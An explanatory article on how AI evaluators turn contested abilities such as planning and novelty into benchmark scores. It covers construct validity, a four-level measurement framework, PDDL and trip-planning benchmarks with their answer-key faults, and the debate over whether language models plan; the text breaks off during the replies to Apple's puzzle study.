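# Measuring contested abilities in AI evaluation: planning and novelty

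## How does an ability without an agreed definition become a score?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how they behave. Evaluators today mostly test large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a request. They usually use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator runs a model on the benchmark and reports the score.

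People agree on what it means to add two integers, so the share of sums a model gets right is a fair measure of how well it adds. Planning and novelty are harder to score because competent people define them differently. "Planning" can mean finding a series of steps that works, finding the most efficient such series, or deciding on the end before starting on the beginning. A text can be new in its wording or in its ideas, and new compared with its author's other work or with everything anyone has written. Evaluators still publish scores for both abilities, and these can be informative, but only to readers who know which definition the evaluator used.

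### Constructs, items and scores

A construct is an attribute, such as planning ability, that people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. The term comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things like personality but had no direct way to check their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalising the idea and applies it to AI capabilities with little change. A construct is contested when competent people define it in different ways.

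GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school arithmetic problems, illustrates the other terms. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks it down as follows. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. An item is one question or task in the test, here a single word problem. The metric is the rule that turns answers into numbers, here "exact match", which gives the model a point only if its answer equals the one in the key. The score is the resulting number, so a model that solved 900 of 1,000 such problems would score 90%.

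NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that a single accuracy figure can describe two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on exactly the items in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them.

Reliability is how far a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement with changes that should not matter. If a model scored 90% on the word problems in one order and 70% on the same problems shuffled, the score would have low reliability. Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about the construct. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are more cautious when readers extend the result to "logical reasoning". The benchmark and scores are the same in both cases, but validity depends on the claim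 they are used to support.

A reliable score can be invalid. If the answer key contains an error, every solver who answers that question correctly loses the same point on every run, so repeating the test will not reveal the error.

### Four levels, from a word to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a disputed term becomes a number, using four levels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted the scheme from political science, where scholars have long had to measure things like democracy and ideology. Adcock and Collier (2001) proposed the original in *Measurement Validity*. They wanted a standard that quantitative and qualitative researchers could share, and they insisted on keeping questions of measurement separate from disputes about concepts.

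The top level is the background concept, meaning everything people associate with the word. The second level is the systematised concept, the explicit definition that an evaluator chooses from among those meanings. The third is the measurement instrument, which consists of the tasks, scoring rules, instructions for human graders and software. The bottom level is the measurements, which are the resulting numbers.

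Four processes connect the levels. Systematisation narrows the background concept to the definition and ties it to things an observer could detect. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument. In application, the evaluator uses the instrument on actual data, and so has to choose what data to collect and from where. In interrogation, the evaluator checks whether the numbers mean what they are supposed to mean, and can go back to revise the instrument or the definition. Wallach and colleagues expect a lot of back and forth in practice, since cost and feasibility often make people rethink a definition.

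Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then picks linguistic patterns that count as demeaning from the research literature, such as equating a group with an animal, and decides to add up the occurrences. These steps are systematisation and involve no software or graders yet. Operationalisation is deciding whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will do the counting, and writing their guidelines.

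Separating these steps helps people tell what they disagree about. If someone objects that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", the dispute is conceptual, and people with no technical training can take part in it. A dispute over a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total is operational, and fixing the bug doesn't change the definition.

### Planning through the four levels

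Planning is a broad concept. *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025), a survey, sorts the metrics in use into five families: correctness, efficiency, consistency and rationality, use of tools, and interaction with people. A model could do well in one family and badly in another.

Suppose an evaluator adopts a systematised concept of planning as producing a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a given goal, where each action is possible when it comes up. If block A is on block B, which is on a table, and the goal is to have B on A, then "lift A, put it on the table, lift B, put it on A" is a plan under this definition. A sequence that starts with lifting B is not a plan, because B can't be lifted while A is on top of it.

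The instrument could be a hundred such problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal notation for planning problems, plus a program that carries out each proposed plan and checks whether it reaches the goal. If 62 plans reach the goal, the measurement is 62%.

The definition already excludes a lot. Under it, a plan that moves the blocks around for twenty pointless steps before reaching the goal is fully correct, but an evaluator who thinks economy is part of planning would object. Other evaluators start from different tasks. Bean and colleagues cite GameTraversalBenchmark, which is described in its title as an evaluation of planning abilities and uses the task of crossing two-dimensional game maps.

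A more radical alternative is to examine the model's internals instead of its finished plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or concept, and that same representation must shape the preceding text so that the word fits. The paper's simplest case is the choice between "a" and "an". If a representation of "accountant" is active before the article appears, and causes the model to write "an", both conditions hold. The paper tests for them by finding and altering representations inside the network, which measures what causes the model's output. A checker of finished plans cannot measure this.

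Examining the results can also change how an ability is defined. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analyzes patterns of success and failure on a PDDL benchmark and finds that two distinct competencies explain them better than a single general ability. An evaluator who accepts this result has reason to split the definition of planning in two, even if the plan checker made no errors.

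### Novelty through the four levels

To measure novelty, an evaluator has to decide early which existing work to compare the output with. This body of work is called the reference set, and evaluators choose very different ones.

One systematised concept is novelty of wording. The instrument splits a text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and calculates the share that do not occur in the reference set. This share is called n-gram novelty, where *n* is the number of words in each sequence. Suppose the reference set consists of the sentence "the ship left the harbour at dawn", and a model writes "at daybreak the vessel sailed from port". None of the new sentence's five three-word sequences occurs in the reference set, so its n-gram novelty is 100%.

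Most readers would say the model has told them nothing new. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) therefore defines novelty as novelty of meaning. Its measure converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, finds the training document closest to the output, and uses the distance between them as the score. If the conversion works as it should, the sentence about the vessel will be very close to the one about the ship and score near zero.

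*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) also requires the output to be good, which neither of these definitions does. Its metric is the harmonic mean of n-gram originality and quality, a kind of average that stays near the lower of the two values. For two numbers *a* and *b*, it is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A string of random words might get 1.0 for originality and 0.1 for quality. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.55, but their harmonic mean is 0.18.

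The reference set varies as much as the formula. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares each idea with the puzzle that prompted it, applying several measures to the same ideas. One measures the distance in meaning between the idea and the puzzle, and another uses four language models to estimate how improbable the idea is given the puzzle. *NoveltyBench* (2025) uses "novelty" to mean diversity among a model's own outputs. A model that gave ten different stale jokes to ten identical requests could score well on diversity but badly against any reference set of published jokes.

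Some choices that look like details change what a score means. Wallach and colleagues discuss a related problem, regurgitation, which is a model's reproduction of passages from its training data. Measuring it requires deciding whether a passage must match for 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) or 50, and whether a translation counts as a near-verbatim copy. These decisions can have financial consequences, because regurgitation matters in copyright disputes.

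### Scores that disagree when nobody has made a mistake

Two evaluators can therefore competently test the same models and get conflicting results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's small model Gemma-2-2B improvises on a poem-writing task where earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. Tests for an internal plan in Gemma come back negative, yet both models write valid poems. An evaluator who defines planning by the product would pass both models, while one who defines it by the internal process would pass only Claude.

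The two definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. The same work found cases in which Gemma-2-2B planned ahead, but towards a wrong answer. These cases count as planning, though done poorly, under the process definition and only as failures under the product definition.

The right measure of "planning" depends on what someone needs to know, so neither evaluator is right about planning in general. A company that needs delivery schedules cares whether the schedules work. A researcher who wants to know whether a model settles on its conclusion before writing out the argument for it needs the other measurement, and couldn't learn this from even a perfect record on delivery schedules. Either result becomes misleading when a headline reports it as "model X can plan" without the definition.

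Some scores are still better than others. If two instruments use the same definition and their results differ widely, at least one is probably faulty. If the definitions also differ, or nobody wrote them down, the difference in results is much weaker evidence of a fault. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, checked whether benchmarks for similar concepts give correlated results. In some cases the concepts were so loosely specified that it was difficult to say whether a validity problem reflected bad measurement or a disagreement about the concept.

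Wallach and colleagues think that this looseness is normal in machine learning, where researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their example is mathematical reasoning, whose meaning educators dispute. The benchmark MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath starts from the contribution that AI might make to mathematical research, and people cite scores on both as evidence of mathematical reasoning. A missing definition can also affect the data. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide privately whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, similarly complain that developers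 often treat labels such as "reasoning" as self-explanatory.

Wallach and colleagues have heard people object that current evaluations kind of work and everybody uses them. They reply that "kind of" is no longer enough once people deploy the systems widely. That seems fair, though they argue from examples and the record of the social sciences, and offer no trial showing that teams measure better when they write out a systematised concept. They also say that the framework is no panacea. In particular, it does not pick the definition. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which is about measurement in economics, observes that a researcher can now have an AI model draft any number of plausible scoring schemes for a concept, each with a slightly different boundary. Choosing among them still takes a theory of the subject and a clear idea of the question.

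### What benchmark authors actually do

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the largest systematic review in this literature of how often people who build benchmarks define what they are testing. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that did not present a new benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. The researchers compared its decisions with human ones on a sample of 50 articles and found good but imperfect agreement. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

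Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the construct they set out to measure (Bean and colleagues call it the "phenomenon"). The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Of all the articles, 53.4% offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

The 47.8% is a share of the definitions, not of the benchmarks, although Bean and colleagues themselves describe it as a share of the benchmarks at one point. By the figures in the results section, about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition and another 22% had none. Together that is roughly 59%, which is consistent with the "more than half" given in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). The raw tallies in the appendix differ somewhat: 225 entries under "contested", 203 under "widely agreed" and 27 under "no definition". They add up to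 ten more than the number of articles, and they put contested definitions slightly ahead of agreed ones. The data therefore support nothing more precise than "about half" for the split between the two.

*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless or misleading, which is a stronger claim than the review supports. A benchmark can reasonably use a contested definition, since anyone who tests planning has to choose one that somebody else rejects, but failing to state the definition is an avoidable defect. For constructs without a consensus, Bean and colleagues suggest that authors at least say what does *not* count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The 53.4% figure could also understate the problem, because the reviewers recorded whether authors addressed the validity of their own benchmark, which an author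 can do with a sentence about how realistic the tasks are.

These percentages are also uncertain because reviewers did not always code papers the same way. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of .524 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed very well on factual matters, such as whether the benchmark was publicly available. But on whether an article defined its phenomenon at all, kappa was .073, barely above chance. It was .317 on whether the definition was contested and .305 on whether the authors had assessed validity. Three of the four headline figures therefore rest on questions that trained experts answered inconsistently.

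Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used language models as graders, and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching works well for an arithmetic problem with one right answer but poorly for planning, because many plans can reach the same goal. It cannot score the novelty of an open-ended text at all, because the answer key would have to include ideas nobody has thought of yet.

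The review covers articles from 2018 to 2024 and deliberately excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it cannot show whether practice has improved since. Official guidance is still at an early stage, and for now whoever writes a test chooses the definition. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that ran until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as only beginning to emerge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), excludes building new evaluations and interpreting results from its scope.

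## How do evaluators turn planning into a test?

Most planning tests for language models use one of four systematised concepts of planning: finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, reasoning about how actions change a situation, making everyday arrangements such as trips and meetings within set limits, or choosing actions as the results of earlier ones come in. The criteria for success differ among the four, and all four kinds of test also require abilities few people would call planning.

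### Finding a sequence of actions that works

The most exact definition comes from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. *Large Language Models for Planning* states it formally. A state is a complete description of a situation at one moment. A transition function *T* gives the result of each action, so taking action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ leads to the state *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ). A planning problem consists of the possible states, the available actions, *T*, an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan leads from the initial state to any goal state.

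Writing out *T* state by state soon becomes impractical. Three blocks on a table have 13 possible arrangements, but ten have almost 59 million. Planning researchers therefore describe each kind of action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what it makes true or false). Fikes and Nilsson introduced this approach in 1971 with a formalism called STRIPS, and PDDL later standardized it, as La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recount in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*.

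A PDDL description consists of a domain, which lists the kinds of action, and a problem, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Blocksworld is a toy domain in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. This is its action for putting a block *x*, already in the hand, on top of a block *y*:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
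               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it. The other three actions are picking a block up from the table, lifting it off another block, and putting it down on the table. Picking up and lifting both require an empty hand and a clear block.

Suppose C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan works:

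| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | C is in the hand, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is in the hand |
| 4 | Put B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is in the hand |
| 6 | Put A on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

No shorter plan exists, because each block has to move at least once and each move takes two actions.

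The goal has two parts, and finishing either one before starting the other forces the solver to undo it. If the solver puts A on B first, the hand can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If the solver puts B on C first, which takes only two actions, A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three, and the solver has to take the whole tower apart. Recovering from either mistake brings the total to ten actions. The six-action plan alternates between the two parts by clearing A, putting B on C, and then putting A on B. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. A planner can't solve it by completing one part of the goal and moving on to the other without ever undoing the first.

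A program called a plan validator, such as the well-known VAL, checks these plans. It checks that each action's preconditions hold in the current state before applying the action's effects, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. If a model's plan for the problem above began with picking up A, the validator would reject it at step 1 because C is still on A. The validator needs no answer key, so it accepts every plan that works, including plans the evaluator never thought of. The usual metric is coverage, the share of problems for which the solver produces a valid plan.

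Coverage gives the ten-action detours full credit. Evaluators who want short plans have to ask for them, as La Malfa and colleagues do in some of their Blocksworld tests by telling the model to use the optimal number of steps. Coverage also gives every invalid plan a zero, whether the plan fails only at the last action or is gibberish. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) therefore proposes extra metrics for comparing invalid plans.

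A model also needs to write its actions in the required format and keep track of the state over many steps. Mistakes in either lower its coverage, even if its overall approach was sound. In the basic form of PDDL, every action has only one possible outcome and the solver knows the whole initial state. Extended versions allow probabilities, quantities and actions that take time, but someone else still sets the goal.

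### Reasoning about actions and change

Coverage reveals little about why a model failed, so some evaluators ask about the pieces of reasoning that seem to go into a plan. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues did this in PlanBench (2023), a benchmark with eight kinds of question that can all be asked about the block problem above.

In plan generation, the model has to produce the plan. In cost-optimal planning, each action has a numerical weight, and the model has to find the plan with the lowest total (with equal weights, the one with six actions). For plan verification, the model receives a sequence of actions and has to decide whether it works. For plan execution, it might have to say where C is after step 2. To test robustness, evaluators restate the same goal, for instance as "B on C and A on B", and check whether the model still solves the problem. For plan reuse, they might next ask for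 B on C alone, which the first four steps already achieve. For replanning, they add an unexpected change, for instance that someone has put C back on A after step 2. To test generalisation, they show the model a few solved problems with a common pattern and ask it to apply the pattern to a new one, such as a taller tower.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), from the same group, describes its tasks as a curriculum in reasoning about actions and change. The group ran its evaluation with automated planning software to remove the subjective judgement central to many earlier tests of reasoning.

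Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *ACPBench Hard*, break the reasoning down further. Their questions are open-ended, so a model has to produce the answer and can't pick it from a list. These are the eight subtasks, with examples from the starting position of the block problem:

| Subtask | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Lift C off A; pick up B |
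| Progression | What changes if the hand lifts C? | C is in the hand and A is clear; C is no longer on A or clear, and the hand is no longer empty |
| Fact reachability | Name a fact that can never become true | A is on top of A |
| Action reachability | Name an action that can never become possible | Putting B on B |
| Validation | Which step fails first in "pick up B, put B on C, pick up A"? | The third, because C is on A |
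| Justification | Which steps can go from a plan that first picks up B and puts it down, then follows the six steps above? | The first two |
| Landmarks | Name a fact that must become true in every plan | A is clear |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Lift C off A |

Some of these answers are hard to check. A claim that something can never happen covers every possible sequence of actions, so running one plan through a validator doesn't prove it. Kokel and colleagues wrote a validation algorithm for each subtask. With a few exceptions, the models they tested scored below 65%, and the team judged that the models lacked even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible in a given state.

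Some evaluators test planning with questions that they say a model needs to answer in order to plan. This claim is more convincing for some subtasks than for others. A simple planner can search by checking which actions are possible, working out what each would change, and testing whether the goal has been reached. It doesn't need to identify landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in any successful plan. So a poor score on landmarks is weak evidence that a model can't plan, whereas a model that doesn't know which actions are possible can only produce valid plans by luck or from memory. The next-action subtask is the closest to planning itself, because a model that always answered it correctly could reach any reachable goal by answering it again after every step.

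To answer these questions, models also need to know the vocabulary of formal planning and be thorough, since a list of possible actions that omits one is wrong. None of the ACPBench Hard subtasks requires a complete plan. PlanBench does, and it also covers plan cost. In both benchmarks, the goals are fixed and the outcome of each action is certain.

### Trips, meetings and calendars

In *NATURAL PLAN*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) objected that classical benchmarks, such as those written in PDDL, are not in ordinary language and need experts to write each domain by hand. Their benchmark, also called Natural Plan, has 1,600 items about planning trips, 1,000 about meeting friends around San Francisco, and 1,000 about finding a slot for a work meeting. The prompts include the flight connections, driving times and calendars, so the model doesn't have to look anything up.

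In one trip-planning item, a traveller has 14 days for three cities and wants 6 days in Florence, 5 in Barcelona and 5 in Helsinki. Direct flights run only between Barcelona and each of the other two cities, so Barcelona has to come second. A friend will be in Florence between day 9 and day 14, which puts Florence last. The answer key has Helsinki on days 1–5, Barcelona on days 5–9 and Florence on days 9–14.

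A program extracts the dates and places from the answer and checks that they exactly match the key. This is fair if each item has exactly one solution, and Zheng and colleagues write that they added enough constraints to ensure this.

### Faults in the Natural Plan answer keys

La Malfa and colleagues became suspicious when models did well on calendar scheduling but badly on trip planning, so they inspected the items by hand. They found calendar items that had several valid answers, only one of which was in the answer key.

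An item printed in the Natural Plan paper has the same fault. Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day, and Patrick is free at 9:30–10:30, 12:00–12:30, 13:30–14:00, 14:30–15:00 and 16:30–17:00. Even if meetings can start only on the hour or half hour, six slots work, but only 9:30 counts as correct. Other items include a request for the earliest time, but this one doesn't. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models with an instruction to choose the earliest valid slot unless the task specifies otherwise. Such an instruction would raise a system's score on items like this one without improving its planning.

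The meeting problem printed in the paper has a similar flaw. The goal is to see as many friends as possible, and the opening hours allow two out of three. A valid plan could include John and Joseph or John and Andrew, but the answer key lists only the first pair. Under the exact matching the paper describes, a plan with the second pair would score zero.

The problem with the trip-planning tasks is how they count days. In the example above, the stays add up to 16 days in a 14-day trip, which works only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a travel day only for the city the traveller leaves, and lose points as a result. Counted that way, the example has no solution. GPT-4 also had trouble with this in the original paper. When asked to check a plan for the same trip, it treated the stays as exceeding 14 days and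 shortened two of them.

A careful solver could work out the day-counting convention from the totals, and the five solved examples that Zheng and colleagues put in each prompt also show it. The fault should therefore matter most when later evaluators leave out the examples, and its effect may be large. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on trips and Gemini-3-flash scored 98.4%, although they scored about the same on meetings (85.3% and 84.4%). Day counting seems a likelier explanation for the gap on trips than planning ability, but La Malfa and colleagues confirmed the day-counting habit only for the two GPT-5 models.

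### Checking constraints instead of matching a key

The obvious fix is to check the constraints directly, as Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) do for Natural Plan trips in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*. Instead of requiring an exact match, they report the share of constraints that an itinerary satisfies. This graded score suits their study of how answers improve as a model reasons for longer. It avoids the single-answer problem but changes what the score means, since an itinerary that meets nine out of ten constraints scores 90% and may still be impossible to follow. The day-counting convention also still applies. In one of their examples, stays totaling 23 days have to fit into 18, and an attempt that missed the overlap satisfied none of the constraints.

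TravelPlanner, an earlier benchmark in which models gather travel information with tools, reports partial and complete success separately. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) defines the micro pass rate as the share of all constraints satisfied across all plans, and the macro pass rate as the share of plans that satisfy every constraint. If one plan meets all four of its constraints and another meets three of four, the micro rate is 87.5% and the macro rate is 50%. A plan counts towards the final pass rate only if it meets both the explicit constraints, such as the budget, and unstated commonsense ones.

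Newer benchmarks also score how good a feasible plan is. *WorldTravel* (2026) uses a program to check whether an itinerary meets all its hard constraints, then measures how many softer preferences the feasible itineraries satisfy. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 30 kinds of task, including staff rosters, production schedules and emergency response. Each item comes with a checklist, and if the item has a definite optimum, the plan must reach it.

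La Malfa and colleagues consider the Natural Plan tasks closer to constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that break no rule, than to planning. This seems right for the calendar items. Finding a slot for Harold and Patrick requires comparing two calendars, and there is no series of actions in which one makes the next possible. The trip items are less clear, because flight connections restrict the order of the cities. It is still reasonable to call both tasks planning in the everyday sense, but success on them is weak evidence that a model can solve the block problem.

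These tests also require careful reading, arithmetic with dates, and sometimes guessing an unstated convention correctly. Nearly all of them leave out uncertainty. In Natural Plan, for example, flights are never cancelled and friends are never late.

### Planning while acting

In the tests so far, the model usually commits to a whole plan before any action is carried out. *Large Language Models for Planning* calls this open-loop planning. In closed-loop planning, the model chooses each action after seeing the states its earlier actions led to. The distinction matters for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as search engines or databases.

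Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, test both kinds. They complain that most evaluations of agents report only whether the agent finished the task, which doesn't separate a bad plan from a tool that broke. Their benchmark has 4,209 items in five settings:

- **Holistic planning** (1,109 items): the model writes a complete plan, with every tool call, before acting.
- **Step-wise planning** (900): the model sees a record of earlier actions and their results, and predicts the next one, two or three actions.
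- **Extraneous tools** (1,500): the evaluators add between two and ten irrelevant tools that resemble the useful ones.
- **Broken tools** (300): an important tool returns an error, and a substitute is available.
- **Unsolvable tasks** (400): the request contradicts itself, or some information, image or tool is missing, and the right answer is to refuse.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, marks each plan as correct or incorrect, scores it from 0 to 1, and sorts its errors into six categories, such as broken constraints and invented facts. The judge is given a reference solution, but the rules allow other solutions that work. This method can grade open-ended plans that no validator could parse, but its results are less consistent. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same sets of GPT-5.4 plans three times, the success rate on a task varied by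 6.8 percentage points on average.

GPT-4o did much better at choosing a sensible next move than at writing out a long plan in one go. It was correct on 57.6% of the step-wise items and 19.5% of the holistic ones.

The step-wise setting also differs from real acting because the history comes from a recording, so the model's earlier choices don't affect the situations it faces later. In the broken-tool setting, Sun and colleagues treat switching to the substitute as the best response. That suits a tool that has failed permanently, but retrying might be sensible during a brief outage.

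Sun and colleagues ran live tests on 400 tasks from two other benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. Three models each drafted a plan, received a critique based on the benchmark's error categories, revised the plan and carried it out. The share of correct plans rose by 10.5 to 40.5 percentage points. Execution results improved much less, by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 on ToolSandbox and by 0.03 to 0.07 in average reward on τ²-bench. Better plans helped, but the rise in plan scores overstated the benefit, perhaps because the critique and the grading used the same categories.

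The evaluators considered cost only in a side experiment on 106 items, where they gave alternative tools different prices. Sun and colleagues state that the benchmark does not model actions with uncertain outcomes. A model can turn down a goal in the unsolvable tasks, but it does not choose a goal in any of the four kinds of test.

| Definition of planning | Tests | What counts as success | Other abilities needed | What is left out |
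|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a valid sequence of actions | PDDL problems such as Blocksworld | A validator confirms that every action is possible and the goal holds at the end | Exact formatting, tracking the state over many steps | Optimality and cost unless the evaluator adds them; uncertainty; choosing the goal |
| Reasoning about actions and change | PlanBench, ACPBench Hard | A correct answer to each question | Formal vocabulary, complete lists | A full plan (in ACPBench Hard); uncertainty; choosing the goal |
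| Meeting everyday constraints | Natural Plan, TravelPlanner, WorldTravel, PlanningBench | A match with the key, or every constraint met | Careful reading, date arithmetic, guessing conventions | Uncertainty; often optimality; choosing the goal |
| Choosing actions with feedback | Agent Planning Benchmark | An LLM judge finds the plan sound and complete; for unsolvable tasks, a refusal | Knowing what tools do, reading long records and images | Uncertain outcomes; cost in most items; the model's own past choices in recorded tasks; choosing the goal |

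## Do the plans that language models write show that they can plan?

A validator can confirm that a plan works, but not how the model produced it. The model may have worked the plan out from the rules of the problem or assembled it from similar plans in its training data. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly using Blocksworld and other problems in PDDL. By 2026 the best model was solving about as many new problems as the planning programs that win competitions, even when random strings replaced every meaningful name. This result is hard to explain as copying from training data. But some models that do well on those problems still fail at puzzles that look much simpler.

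### The retrieval argument

The best-known sceptics are Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University, who created PlanBench. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) describes ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, which produce text that resembles what they saw in training. On this view, retrieval is enough for many tasks and can yield a correct plan for a familiar kind of problem, but it can't reliably find a sequence of actions for an unfamiliar one.

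The group tests this idea with obfuscation, which means replacing the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones while keeping its structure. Under obfuscation, the Blocksworld action for putting one block on another might look like this:

```
(:action kz81
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (and (wp4 ?a) (rj27 ?b))
  :effect (and (m9c ?a ?b) (rj27 ?a) (tt5)
               (not (wp4 ?a)) (not (rj27 ?b))))
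```

Here "wp4" stands for "holding", "rj27" for "clear", and so on. Classical planners, which search for plans using only the formal rules, solve this version just as easily as the original. A model that relied only on the rules would too. If a model's score drops sharply, the model was relying partly on the meanings of the original words.

Among the ordinary language models of the time, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B did best on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, scoring 62.6%. It scored 0.8% on Mystery Blocksworld, which consists of the same problems with the names changed. No other ordinary model reached 5% on that version.

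Such a drop could also occur in a model that can plan, because words like "holding" and "clear" carry useful information. People would probably also find it harder to plan with nonsense names. Valmeekam and colleagues tried to rule this out by including a translation of the nonsense names in the prompt. Language models are good at translating, so a model that could combine translation with block stacking should have recovered most of its score. GPT-4 reached only 10%, compared with about 35% with the ordinary names.

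Obfuscation is therefore more informative when a model passes than when it fails. A model that still succeeds on renamed problems can't have depended on the original names, but a failure could mean either that the model lost useful hints or that it was never planning at all.

### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it on PlanBench:

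| Test | o1-preview's result |
|---|---|
| 600 Blocksworld problems | 97.8% correct |
| The same problems with Mystery names | 52.8% correct |
| The same problems with new random strings | 37.3% correct |
| 110 larger Blocksworld problems, needing 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% correct |
| 100 Blocksworld problems with no solution | 27% identified as unsolvable |

The group generated the random strings in case the older Mystery names were in the training data. It switched to a full PDDL description at the same time, so contamination may not explain the whole fall from 52.8% to 37.3%. Earlier models had scored zero on the random strings.

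On the unsolvable problems, o1-preview gave a complete and necessarily wrong plan 54% of the time, and an empty plan with no explanation another 19% of the time.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they changed the argument. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that o1 seemed to be an approximate *reasoner*, different in kind from earlier models. So by 2024 the sceptics had stopped applying the original retrieval argument to the newest systems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, treats reasoning models as much better at generating plans but still prone to mistakes, and recommends pairing them with a program that checks their output.

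### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple raised a different doubt in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger step by step without changing the rules. Most of the debate that followed was about two of these puzzles.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

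The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each did well on small puzzles but solved almost none beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, and in River Crossing at only three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

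Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. The comment makes three main criticisms of the experiments.

Apple's original test included some puzzles that had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three people. It scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

**Some answers were too long to write.** Each move takes about 10 tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need roughly 82,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were limited to 64,000. Lawsen also cites a model output that listed only some of the moves, with a note that it stopped there to keep the answer short.

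**A different answer format gave different results.** Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and their answers were very accurate.

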